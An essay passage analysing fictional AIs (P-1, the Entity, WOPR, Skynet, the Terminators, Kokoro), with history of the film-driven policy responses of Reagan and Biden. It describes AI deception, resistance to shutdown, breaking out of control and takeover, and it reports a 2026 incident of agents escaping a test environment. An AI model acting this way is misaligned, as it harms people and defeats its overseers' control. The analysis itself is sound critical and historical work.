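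For a few minutes, P-1 seems to grow up morally. When it lets the soldiers in, it gives up what it has wanted most since before it could speak, because people would otherwise die. That looks like an act of conscience, though P-1 may have risked less than it appeared to, since the ending hints that part of it was elsewhere. But once Burgess is dead, P-1 kills the people it has just spared, with nothing to gain. It has become attached to one person and can't extend the feeling to anyone else.

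Reviewers disagreed about how mature P-1 is. PaperBackSwap's *The Adolescence of P-1* reproduces a review credited to the *New York Times* that calls P-1 "little more than a baby emotionally". SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) describes a curious boy who has become "a murderous man" and is accountable for what he does. The *Times* phrase fits the last scene better, but the murder of Burke is an adult's crime, planned and committed for a reason. Kirkus Reviews nonetheless found the character "outrageously fetching".

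Months later Burgess's widow, Linda, visits the computer lab at Waterloo and sadly types "p 1" on a terminal. As she turns to go, the terminal prints "OOLCAY ITAY", which is Pig Latin for "cool it". Like Burgess at the start, the soldiers have mistaken the program's silence for proof that it was dead.

### The Entity

Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) opens aboard the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian stealth submarine. An artificial intelligence deceives the crew into firing a torpedo that sinks their own boat. Everyone on board dies, and the program, which calls itself the Entity, disappears into the world's networks. Late in the film, the American Director of National Intelligence admits that the Entity was a cyberweapon and that sabotaging the *Sevastopol* was meant to test its abilities. The test succeeded, but the Entity's owners lost control of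 it.

Governments respond by trying to capture the Entity. A two-part key opens a chamber in the wreck where the program's original source code is stored, and whoever has the code can control the program or destroy it. Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise), an agent of the secret Impossible Missions Force, intends to destroy it, which makes him an enemy of nearly everyone else who is after the key, including his own government.

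The Entity can reach defence, intelligence and financial networks, but it does much of its work by lying. In Venice it breaks into the team's radio link, imitates Hunt's colleague Benji and steers Hunt into a fight while a friend of his dies elsewhere. It has no body, so it needs people for anything physical. Its main agent in the first film is Gabriel, a killer from Hunt's past who trusts its forecasts completely. The Entity predicts that Gabriel's lieutenant, Paris, will betray him because Hunt has spared her life. Gabriel tries to murder her, and she then saves Hunt and tells him what the key is for. Because Gabriel's attack helped cause the betrayal, the forecast is hard to distinguish from an instruction.

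In the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity has dropped Gabriel, but a doomsday cult now works for it. One cultist has infiltrated the crew of an American submarine, and another gets close enough to attack during a crisis meeting with the President. The Entity is seizing the nuclear powers' arsenals. It shows Hunt a vision of nuclear war and demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa, where it could survive such a war.

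Hunt's team defeats the Entity by tricking it into entering a small physical drive when it thinks it is entering the bunker's mainframe. The trick requires both the module that holds the source code, which Hunt dives to the *Sevastopol* to recover, and the Poison Pill, a program written by Luther Stickell, the team's hacker. By the last minutes the Entity controls every nuclear weapon in the world. Hunt connects the two devices while parachuting from a plane, and Grace, a thief who has joined the team, traps the Entity just before it can launch them. At the end she hands Hunt the drive in Trafalgar Square. The Entity still exists, so the world's safety now depends on Hunt not wanting to use it.

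The films make clear that the Entity wants to survive, which explains the bunker. But they don't give a convincing reason for the war, and without the war it wouldn't need a bunker. Fear of the source code would give it a motive to go after Hunt, but hardly to kill everyone else.

The Entity's original purpose suggests a better answer. The Americans built it to make a crew destroy itself, and it may be doing the same thing on a larger scale. President Erika Sloane has to decide whether to order a preemptive nuclear strike before she loses control of her own missiles. She refuses to order the strike, which would have made her country do what the *Sevastopol* did. The plot supports this reading, but the films do little to develop it, perhaps because McQuarrie's team came up with the Entity only after Nicholas Hoult, who had been cast as a human villain, left the production in 2020.

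### From occupied computers to false information

Ryan's publisher described him as "a trouble-shooter in the computer industry", and The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) notes how much mainframe jargon he put into the novel. Ryan treats a network as territory. When Burgess asks P-1 for a report, it gives the number of systems it holds and the amount of memory in them, much as an army might report captured towns. The computers' owners keep using them and mostly notice nothing. P-1 could do them terrible harm, but it doesn't try to govern them, and it lies mostly to stay hidden.

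In McQuarrie's Mission: Impossible films, people rely on networks to find out what is going on. The Entity needs to control what a submarine crew thinks is in the water, or whose voice an agent hears in his ear. People then do the damage with their own weapons, so it doesn't matter how many machines the Entity has captured.

Ryan's P-1 kills Burke much as the Entity kills the crew of the *Sevastopol*, by showing a false picture to someone who has to trust a screen. In 1977 a flight controller was in that position, but few other people were. Most learned about the world from newspapers, broadcasts and each other, and a program that had captured every mainframe in America still couldn't control what they believed. By 2023 most people in rich countries got their news, messages and money through computers. The Entity can rule by deception because its audience now depends on screens as the flight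 controller did, so the writers didn't need to imagine a cleverer computer.

The technical detail in Ryan's novel has aged better than its memory sizes, which are given in megabytes. A real program, Creeper, had already moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, in 1971, though it did little except print a taunt. According to Palo Alto Networks, it took about ten years after the novel for a real program, the Morris worm, to spread by methods like P-1's. Scientific American credits *The Shockwave Rider* and *The Adolescence of P-1* with helping to promote the idea of self-copying programs. The *Mission: Impossible* films are much vaguer about how the Entity gets into computer systems.

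Heroes can't storm a network, so both writers give the machine a reason to move into one secure place. P-1 wants room to think, and the Entity is about to destroy the network it lives in. The third *Terminator* film, where Skynet is also software on ordinary computers, has no such target. A program that can copy itself has little reason to move without leaving a copy behind, as Ryan acknowledges in the last scene of his novel. In *The Final Reckoning*, however, the audience has to accept that the whole Entity went into the drive.

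### President Biden at Camp David

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had watched *Dead Reckoning* with Biden one weekend at Camp David. If the President "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI before that movie," Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about." Fortune (2023) published the remark on the day of the signing.

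Two days later, Fortune reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club went further with its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*. Journalists had an appealing precedent in Ronald Reagan, who watched *WarGames* in 1983.

Reed had said much less than that. He spoke wryly and didn't credit the film with changing any decision. As Popverse points out, he also said that the order had been months in the making and that Biden was already "impressed and alarmed" by the technology. The date of the viewing is unclear. Scientists had also been giving Biden demonstrations, including one of how AI could model a once-in-a-century flood.

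Biden's order shows little sign of the film's influence. The Entity is a government weapon that its own government lost, whereas the best-known requirements in the order applied to private companies. The film may well have made his worries more vivid, but there is no evidence that the order would have been different, or come later, if he had not seen it.

Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and four months before *The Final Reckoning* opened in American cinemas.

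## WarGames and the computer that learns that nuclear war cannot be won

Ronald Reagan's viewing of *WarGames* in June 1983 is better documented than Biden's of *Dead Reckoning*, though the documents don't support everything in the usual account. John Badham directed the film from a script by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. It opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, earned about $125 million on a budget of $12 million and received three Oscar nominations. In the film, a supercomputer nearly starts a nuclear war because a teenager asks it to play a game, and stops because it works out that nobody can win. It has no wish to rule anyone or even to survive.

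### The game

WarGames begins with a surprise drill in which missile crews receive an order to launch and many officers can't bring themselves to turn their keys. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, concludes that the launch control centres would work better without people. Control of the missiles goes to WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a NORAD computer that continuously runs simulated wars and learns from them. Like Colossus, it gets control because its makers think people are too weak for the job.

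David Lightman, a Seattle high-school student, has his home computer dial telephone numbers in Sunnyvale, California, to find a games company. He reaches an unidentified machine that offers a list of games, including chess and "Global Thermonuclear War". David learns that the machine is connected to an early AI researcher called Stephen Falken, and guesses that the password is Joshua, the name of Falken's dead son. The machine is WOPR, also called Joshua. David plays "Global Thermonuclear War" as the Soviet side and targets American cities.

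WOPR's simulated attack appears on the screens at NORAD, where the officers mistake it for a real one. David breaks the connection, but WOPR keeps playing. It doesn't understand the difference between a simulation and a war, and its builders gave it little chance to learn. It does much the same calculations in both, and McKittrick's reform has connected the results to real missiles. WOPR is showing the officers the state of the game and, unlike the Entity, isn't trying to deceive anybody.

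The FBI arrests David and takes him to NORAD, where McKittrick suspects him of working for the Soviets. He escapes, and he and his friend Jennifer find Falken living under a false name on an island off Oregon. When they get him back to NORAD, WOPR is displaying a full Soviet first strike and the generals are about to retaliate. Falken and the teenagers persuade them to wait until someone confirms an explosion. Three air bases that should have been destroyed report no damage, so NORAD prepares to stand down.

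WOPR is still playing to win. The Soviet attack is only simulated, but WOPR starts trying one launch code after another so that it can fire the real American missiles itself. Nobody can log in to stop it, and shutting it down would be worse, because the system launches every missile if the computer goes dead.

Falken and David then get WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself. A careful player can always avoid losing, so the game is always a draw when both sides play carefully. After a long run of draws, WOPR finds the launch codes. Instead of using them, it runs through every nuclear war it has devised, and each one ends with the words "WINNER: NONE". It tells Falken that this is "a strange game" in which "the only winning move is not to play", gives back control of the missiles and suggests a game of chess.

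WOPR learns from noughts and crosses that a game may have no winning strategy, then runs simulations to check whether nuclear war is such a game. This is sensible reasoning, but it comes oddly late for a computer that has been simulating nuclear wars all along. Perhaps WOPR had only compared its plans with each other and never checked whether the best one was any good, a mistake that human war planners can also make.

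### Futile or wrong

Like M-5, WOPR abandons what it was programmed to do when nobody can stop it. The case for calling this conscience is better than it first looks. A draw at noughts and crosses is no worse than not playing. If WOPR saw nuclear war the same way, it would have no reason to prefer peace to a drawn war. But WOPR calls not playing a *winning* move, so it must count something in those wars as a loss, and the obvious candidate is the dead. Futility also matters morally in the just war tradition, which holds that a war is right only if it has a reasonable chance of success, partly because a hopeless war kills people for nothing.

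The case against WOPR having a conscience is stronger. It never mentions the dead, and it learned its lesson from tic-tac-toe, a game without victims. It talks about winning, then proposes chess, which can be won. It seems to be giving up on a bad game, as a player would. Nothing in the film suggests that it would have refused to fight if victory had been certain. It already had the launch codes, so it could have attacked if one simulation had produced an American victory.

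WOPR's restraint therefore depends on the state of military technology. Less than three months before the film opened, Reagan had called on scientists to develop weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. If such a defense had worked, some of WOPR's simulated wars might have had a winner, and it would then have had no objection to them. Better weapons would not have removed M-5's objection, because it objected to murder itself.

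Falken is the best evidence that believing nuclear war is futile isn't enough to make someone try to prevent it. He has thought for years that it is as pointless as noughts and crosses, but the belief that eventually stops WOPR has only made him apathetic. He waits on his island for the end of the world until two teenagers, David and Jennifer, give him the will to prevent it. John Wood plays Falken and also voices WOPR, which is fitting because the computer comes to share its maker's opinion.

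### The officers who didn't turn their keys

The officers who refused to launch during the drill were right, if only by luck, because no attack was under way. McKittrick treats their reluctance as a defect, but it could have stopped a war that started by mistake. The two-man rule requires two people to act together to launch, but by the time WOPR searches for the launch codes, there is nobody in the control centres to refuse.

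McKittrick has an argument for replacing the officers with a computer. Deterrence works only if the other side expects retaliation, and an officer who won't launch in a drill he believes to be real may not launch in a war. But giving the job to WOPR probably makes retaliation even less likely. WOPR learns that nobody wins a nuclear war, and since that would be just as true after a real Soviet attack, it would presumably refuse to launch.

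The people at NORAD save themselves, for a while, by checking the computer's report against something the computer doesn't control. A general can telephone an air base to find out whether it has been destroyed, while the flight controller whom P-1 deceived had no such check. Robert Denerstein, reviewing the film for the *Rocky Mountain News*, complained that the adults don't ask the obvious questions, and they do take a long time to ask whether the bases are still there.

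Real officials relied on the same kind of check. In 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to President Carter about false alarms that had led bomber crews to start their engines. According to Time's summary of the memo, Brown admitted that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead people, but said there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, quotes Brown as relying on "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, and McKittrick's reform removes safeguards of this kind.

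### False alarms and a helpful expert

One of several incidents Brown had to explain happened on 9 November 1979, when data simulating a missile attack got into the live side of the computer system at NORAD's complex in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The simulation ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD took eight minutes to decide with confidence that there was no attack. The National Security Archive reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone the President when the warning turned out to be false.

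Accounts of what caused the false alarm differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes it to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, while the National Security Archive attributes it to routine testing of an overworked computer. NORAD's commander later said that the precise failure couldn't be replicated (UPI, 2019). Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of the "tremendous danger".

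More false warnings followed in the spring of 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo of 6 June, reports that the second one that week had led some bomber crews to start their engines again. Notes in the National Security Archive describe displays that showed 200 or 2,000 missiles and differed between command centres. They trace the fault to a bad chip. The disagreement between the centres was useful because it gave a sceptical officer a reason to doubt all of them.

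The false alarms could easily have shaped the later drafts of *WarGames*, but the Air Force Historical Foundation makes the stronger claim that the 1979 incident inspired the film. The incident closely resembles the film, since in both a simulated attack appeared on screens meant for real ones. But the Foundation also dates the film to 1980, and Lasker and Parkes had started in 1979 with a quite different idea. *The Genius* was about a dying scientist inspired by Stephen Hawking and the rebellious boy who understands him, and it had no hackers. Peter Schwartz of the Stanford Research Institute told them about the bright young people who were starting to break into computers. They also visited NORAD and met its commander, James Hartinger, the model for the film's general.

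The writers' most important adviser was Willis Ware, who had warned about the security of shared computers in a 1967 paper. Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a 2016 history of cyber war, describes how they met. Lasker and Parkes had learned David's dialling trick from a hacker friend, but they doubted that a military computer would be on a public telephone line. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Ware worked, so he rang and asked. Ware told them not to worry. He said that the only completely secure computer is one that nobody can use, and that although the NORAD computer was supposed to be closed, some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

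Ware's advice makes David's break-in more believable than WOPR's search for the codes. In testimony to Congress in October 1983, Ware recommended that computers disconnect anyone who gets a password wrong three or five times. A similar limit on guesses at the launch codes would have stopped WOPR almost at once.

### Reagan's question

Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The War Zone's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* gives the same date as Kaplan and links to the Reagan Library's list of films the President saw. Accounts of what he did next rest on recollection. According to Kaplan, Reagan met officials and members of Congress the following Wednesday to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks. During the meeting he put down his cards, told them the plot, and asked General John Vessey, chairman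 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

An earlier account in the Los Angeles Times (1991) puts the meeting two days after the viewing, which would make it a Monday. The difference is small, but it suggests that people may also have embellished the dialogue when retelling the story.

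Kaplan says the question set off fifteen months of memos and studies, which ended in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), signed on 17 September 1984. He credits the drafting to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who had supplied Vessey's answer. The directive set up a committee on the security of telecommunications and computers, chaired by whoever held Latham's post. It gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service.

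The surviving documents describe a more routine origin for the directive. According to a cover note of 7 September 1983, attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a National Security Council staff member, Ken de Graffenreid, had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications policy. The group first met on 29 August, and the NSA prepared the draft. Neither the note nor the draft mentions *WarGames*.

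According to the note, adding "Automated Information Systems" significantly changed the scope of the old policy. This is the change we would expect if the film had influenced the policy, and the group met about twelve weeks after Reagan saw it, so the documents are compatible with Kaplan's story. They are equally compatible with officials catching up with technology, which is the reason given in the opening lines of the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). An undated White House draft of the policy identifies the danger as the "hostile intelligence threat", which means foreign spies rather than teenage hackers like the one in the film.

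Kaplan's own book also shows that the NSA had set up a Computer Security Center before Reagan saw the film. The President's question most likely helped officials who already wanted a stronger policy.

The NSA's new powers didn't last. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving a spy agency a say over civilian computers, and Congress passed his bill to prevent it. Kaplan writes that the directive would have put every computer in America under the NSA's gaze. The 1983 draft was milder, at least for private companies, because the government would only have encouraged them to protect their systems. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive in July 1990.

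### The film in Congress

On 26 September 1983 a House subcommittee opened three days of hearings on computer security. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) records that members watched a short clip of *WarGames* to see how easily an outsider could get into a computer. The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young hackers from Wisconsin who had broken into machines at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. They had created an account at Los Alamos named "Joshua".

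The hackers hadn't needed much ingenuity to get into Los Alamos, which had never changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual. When a congressman asked Patrick, one of them, when he had begun to wonder whether he was doing wrong, he said, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." Robert Bloch, the author of *Psycho*, had a similar worry about the film. He praised it in *Starlog* magazine but couldn't accept David as a hero.

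The subcommittee used the film to introduce the problem, but its report found that the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the computers, not from hackers. Ware, who had made David's break-in plausible, said much the same about business systems when he testified, telling Congress to worry more about employees.

Podgor's *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* explains that Congress passed its first law aimed directly at computer abuse on 12 October 1984. The idea for such a law predates *WarGames*. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on an earlier computer-crime bill on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. The film and the 414s gave lawmakers a vivid example of a problem that some of them had been studying for years.

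NSDD-145 and the 1984 law deal with people who get into computers without permission, not with McKittrick's decision to take the officers out of the launch centres. As Kaplan understands it, Reagan's question to Vessey was about the break-in too, but an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) argues that the film also reinforced the President's existing fear of nuclear war.

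## Skynet and the reprogrammed killer in the Terminator stories

James Cameron's film *The Terminator* opened in October 1984, less than a year and a half after *WarGames*, and its computer, Skynet, also works for NORAD. Unlike WOPR, which returns control of the missiles, Skynet fires them and then spends three decades hunting the survivors. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a machine that Skynet built to kill people becomes attached to a boy and asks his mother to destroy it so that the war won't happen.

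### How the war starts

Neither film shows Skynet. The audience hears about it mainly from two characters sent back from 2029, whose accounts differ on an important point.

In the first film, Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot assassin with human flesh over a metal skeleton, to kill a waitress named Sarah Connor before she gives birth to John, who will lead the human resistance. Kyle Reese, a soldier, comes to protect her. He tells her that the military's new computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says the system then became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond". Reese grew up after the war, so he is repeating what others told him. He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch Skynet off.

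In *Terminator 2*, another T-800 gives a more detailed history. A company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its computers fly the stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from people. It learns fast and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. The people in charge panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching its missiles at Russia because it knows that Russia will retaliate against the United States, and three billion people die.

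An essay on the website of Rhizome, a digital art organisation, describes Skynet as "a Reagan-like satellite defense system". The comparison with Reagan's missile shield suits the name, but Skynet could start the war only because it also controls the bombers and missiles.

If Skynet attacked after people tried to shut it down, it was defending itself, which is a better excuse than Reese allows it. But self-defense excuses little of what Skynet did. A small number of people tried to turn it off, and it killed billions who had never heard of the attempt. It then built extermination camps for survivors who had little chance of shutting it down. Skynet also built the T-800, which may be repeating Skynet's version of events, although the film never hints that this version is false.

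Skynet's original purpose could explain its behavior in both versions. Its builders wanted it to find and destroy threats, and they had foreign threats in mind. But the operators who tried to shut it down endangered it more than the Russians did. Skynet may have kept the same goal and only counted more people as enemies. The films don't confirm this, but it would explain why Skynet treats all of humanity as a military target.

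Skynet also finds a way to win the war that WOPR judged unwinnable. WOPR simulated a conflict between two countries, and both lost every time. Falken's lesson about noughts and crosses would not have stopped Skynet, which belongs to neither side once its operators turn on it. It can attack one country with the other's missiles, and the retaliation that was supposed to deter such an attack then destroys the second country.

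In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the heroes search for Skynet's core and discover that Skynet is software spread over thousands of ordinary computers, with no centre to destroy.

### Obedience and learning

In *Terminator 2*, the human resistance captures a T-800 and reprograms it to protect and obey John Connor before sending it back to 1995, when he is ten. Skynet has sent a newer model, the shape-shifting T-1000, to kill him.

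John finds out in a car park that the T-800 has to obey him. Two men come over to see whether he needs help, and John stops it just before it shoots one of them. He forbids it to kill people. When it asks why, he can only say that you just can't, and it accepts the rule without a reason.

For a long time after this, the Terminator behaves well only because it is obeying John. When he orders it to help rescue Sarah from a psychiatric hospital, it shoots a guard in the legs and remarks that he'll live, because John has forbidden killing but not wounding. Later, when police surround the Cyberdyne building, it destroys their cars with a machine gun and checks that there are no human casualties. A machine with no feeling for the police would do the same under John's order.

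A comparison with the T-1000 shows that the T-800's rule against killing has little to do with its character. In the screenplay, which the Atari computer magazine ST News reproduced as *Terminator II*, both machines need a vehicle at about the same moment. The T-1000 stabs a tanker driver and walks past him without looking. A pickup pulls up beside the T-800, which takes it by saying, "We need your truck." John had already ordered the T-800, in the car park, not to kill anyone.

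The T-800 also learns things unrelated to right and wrong. John teaches it slang and hand signs. In ST News' *Terminator II Part VII*, a later instalment of the same screenplay, an engineer's key card fails to open a laboratory door at Cyberdyne. The T-800 says, "Let me try mine," and readies a grenade launcher. Nobody ordered it to joke, so this is good evidence that it is picking up human habits. Since killers can have a sense of humour too, the joke doesn't show that the T-800 is developing a conscience.

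The extended version of the film explains how the T-800 can learn. Skynet turns off the learning function in the Terminators it sends out alone, apparently because it doesn't want them to think too much. To turn the function on, Sarah and John have to open the T-800's head and remove its processor, which shuts the machine down. Sarah picks up a hammer to smash the chip, and John talks her out of it. Cameron cut the scene from the cinema release and replaced it with dialogue in which the T-800 says it can already learn. William Wisher, who wrote the script with Cameron, told Carr (2017) that, as far as he knew, the extra scenes in the special editions had been in the script and were cut in editing.

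The cut changes why the T-800 can learn. In the cinema version, any Terminator can learn, and the one in the first film never met anyone who wanted to teach it. In the extended version, Skynet prevents its own soldiers from learning as a precaution, and the T-800 can change only because Sarah Connor, who has every reason to destroy it, puts its chip back.

The reprogrammed Terminator first shows a sign of moral learning when it asks John why people cry. He says that people can hurt even when nothing is physically wrong with them. John didn't tell it to ask, and the answer does little to help it protect him.

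The T-800 still doesn't understand the rule against killing. When Sarah decides to murder Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, John wants to stop her, but the T-800 points out that killing Dyson might prevent the war. John asks whether it still hasn't worked out why you can't kill people, and it has no answer. Sarah holds Dyson at gunpoint in front of his family but can't bring herself to shoot, even though she believes his death might save three billion people and nobody has ordered her to spare him. Linda Hamilton, who plays Sarah, called the T-800 "a better human than I am", but in this part of the film Sarah is the one with a conscience.

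### Is the ending earned?

The film ends in a steel mill. The T-1000 is dead, and John has thrown the remains of the first film's Terminator into the molten metal. The T-800 says that its chip must be destroyed too, since someone could use it to build Skynet. John orders it to stay, but it refuses. It can't destroy itself, so it asks Sarah to lower it into the steel. Before Sarah does so, it tells John, "I know now why you cry" (quoted in Screenplay How To's *Terminator 2 Analysis*).

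Afterwards Sarah says that if a machine can learn "the value of human life", maybe people can too. Roberts (2026) quotes the line with approval in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*. The evidence is mixed on whether the T-800 has learned this.

The T-800 disobeys John and gives up its existence, acting against both its orders and its interest, as M-5 did. But it may still be serving its given purpose. The resistance sent it to keep John alive, and another Skynet would be the greatest danger to him. A bodyguard that cared only about its mission might well overrule a crying boy to protect him. Colossus also disobeyed its owners, and its disobedience should not be called conscience.

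Its remark to John about crying is harder to explain that way. Only Sarah has to work the hoist, so the T-800 gains nothing by comforting him. It has also found part of the answer John couldn't give in the car park, when it asked why it shouldn't kill people. Killing is wrong partly because of the pain it causes the people who are left, and the machine has now caused that kind of pain and recognised it. This seems to be a real moral discovery, and the film builds up to it patiently.

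Sarah says the T-800 has learned the value of human life, but the film only shows it learning what one boy's grief means. It leaves an armed bar owner alive before it meets John, but nobody has taught it anything by then. After John orders it not to kill in the car park, it is never free to kill a stranger, so the film can't show it choosing to spare one. When killing Dyson looks useful, it sees no objection apart from the order. The ending works as a story about John and the T-800, but the audience has to take it on trust that the machine values anyone else's life.

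In *Terminator 2*, people capture the T-800 and rewrite its instructions before a child starts teaching it. The machine doesn't choose its new purpose, though Screenplay How To sees the film as proof that "a thing built for one purpose can choose another". John Connor has the same initials as Jesus Christ, as the SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film notes, but the T-800 is the one that dies to save mankind. The entry calls the film fundamentally an action thriller.

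In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the machine changes without being reprogrammed. A T-800 sent by Skynet kills the young John in 1998, then has no further orders because Skynet no longer exists in this timeline. It settles down with a woman and her son, gradually comes to understand what it took from Sarah, and starts sending her anonymous warnings whenever another Terminator is about to arrive. This should be a better case of conscience than the one in *Terminator 2*, because nobody has forbidden the machine to kill. Unfortunately, most of the change happens off screen, and the audience learns about it from the machine's own account.

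### Why one story can hold both machines

Skynet and the T-800 come from the same technology, and in *Terminator 2* both can learn, but they learn from very different people. Skynet controls a nuclear arsenal for 25 days, and the film tells us only that humans tried to turn it off after it became self-aware, nothing else about its dealings with them. The T-800 spends its time with a boy who likes having it around and answers its questions, though not always well.

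Having a body also matters to whether a machine develops a conscience. The T-800 has to ride in cars with the people it protects, they dig bullets out of its back, and Sarah can hold its processor in her hand. Skynet never has to depend on anyone like that, and it can destroy a city without seeing the people it kills. But a body is not enough, because the T-1000 uses its own, which can imitate any person it touches, to get close to its victims.

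Skynet's job is to look for enemies, and the T-800's is to keep somebody alive. A protective purpose is only a partial safeguard, since the T-800 was protecting John when it nearly shot the man in the car park.

The Terminators in the first two films are the same model with the same face. The one in *The Terminator* hunts down the women named Sarah Connor in the telephone book. The resistance reprogrammed the second to protect John Connor, but without John's teaching it would have killed people to do so. That teaching therefore seems to matter most, although John could teach it only because adults had already made it obey him. Nobody in the films has that kind of control over Skynet once it becomes self-aware.

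### Kokoro

In the animated series *Terminator Zero* (2024), which Mattson Tomlin created for Netflix, the same machine carries out a takeover and faces a moral decision. In Tokyo in 1997, Malcolm Lee has built an artificial intelligence called Kokoro, a Japanese word for the heart or mind, to oppose Skynet. Judgment Day is hours away, and before connecting Kokoro to the outside world he tries to persuade it that people deserve protection.

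Kokoro studies human history and reaches a verdict much like Skynet's. Malcolm admits that he can't name a period when humanity lived in peace, and appeals instead to the human will to survive. This argument is weak because Skynet also has a strong will to survive.

Then Skynet launches its missiles, and Malcolm activates Kokoro before the two of them have agreed on anything. Kokoro takes control of robots all over Japan, which overpower the army and round up the population. It offers to protect the Japanese from Skynet if they submit, and defends the takeover by pointing out that science fiction writers have enslaved robots in their stories.

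Malcolm tells Kokoro about his wife's death and admits that he comes from the future, where people shunned him for suggesting that the nature of machines could change. A Terminator kills him, and Kokoro finally decides to defend humanity.

Kokoro gives up very little by its decision, although the series makes Malcolm's honesty and death look decisive. Kokoro keeps control of Japan, and it would have had to fight Skynet anyway, because Skynet wants to destroy it too. Unlike the T-800, which gave up its existence, Kokoro agrees to defend people who are now its subjects, a bargain Colossus might have offered.

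Malcolm's son Kenta makes the last human decision, whether to set off an electromagnetic pulse that would disable Kokoro. The Terminator urges him to do it, and tells him that he will one day make peace with Skynet. Kenta learns that Skynet will attack again and leaves Kokoro running. His reasons are good, but like the people who built Skynet, he trusts a machine with his country's defence because he fears an enemy's weapons. Netflix cancelled the series after one season, so viewers never found out whether Kokoro kept its side of the bargain.

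### What Cameron says now

AI researchers often complain that Terminator pictures distort the public's idea of their work, but Cameron regards his story as a warning that people ignored. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* describes a July 2023 interview in which he told CTV News, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." He was joking, and he slightly overstated how much of a warning the first film was. *The Terminator* began with a fever dream about a metal torso dragging itself along with kitchen knives, and Cameron set out to make something like a slasher film. Skynet gets only a few lines in it. The warning about military computers is much clearer in *Terminator 2*, which mentions crewless bombers and the bill that funds Skynet.

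In 2023, Cameron said that the "weaponization of AI" was the biggest danger. He predicted the equivalent of a nuclear arms race, in which each side builds the weapons because it is sure the other side will. Computers might then fight a war "at a speed humans can no longer intercede", with nobody able to calm it down. This is close to Reese's line about the microsecond, but it is more plausible than the film's plot because two obedient systems could fight such a war without hating people or even noticing them.

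Cameron also said that companies developing AI for market share are teaching it greed, and that those developing it for defence are teaching it paranoia. This description fits Skynet well but is harder to apply to real systems, because a product's purpose doesn't automatically become the software's character, and he offered no evidence that it does.

James Cameron isn't against AI as such. According to Gameblog's *Personne n'a écouté James Cameron, le réalisateur de Terminator en 1984*, he wants strict rules to prevent an arms race and thinks AI could help with special effects and editing, but doesn't believe it can replace authentic human emotion. *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his description of generative AI as "all of human art and human experience put into a blender". In 2023 he told CTV he would take AI screenwriters seriously if one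 won an Oscar, and suggested waiting twenty years to see. Roberts thinks Hollywood, and Cameron himself, should pay more attention to the message of *Terminator 2*.

The films came up again in July 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported the nickname "Skynet Day" for the Associated Press in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. The Star's version of the story, *'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), notes that Cameron wrote his screenplay before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was born. The nickname fits the third film's Skynet, which spreads from computer to computer, better than Cameron's original. That Skynet didn't have to break in anywhere, because Congress had paid for it and the military had given it control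 of the weapons.

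## I, Robot and the takeover for humanity's own good

Kokoro's complaint that science fiction writers have enslaved robots applies most obviously to Isaac Asimov. Tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, he gave his own robots built-in rules against hurting or disobeying people. He and several other writers also worked out how a machine could take power by following those rules. In the best-known version, Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), a computer puts Chicago under curfew for people's own protection, and a robot that can break the rules helps to stop it.

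### Three rules in order

Roger Clarke, in an essay on the rules, dates them to 1940, when Asimov formulated them with John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who had written "The Machine". They first appeared in print in Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) as the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
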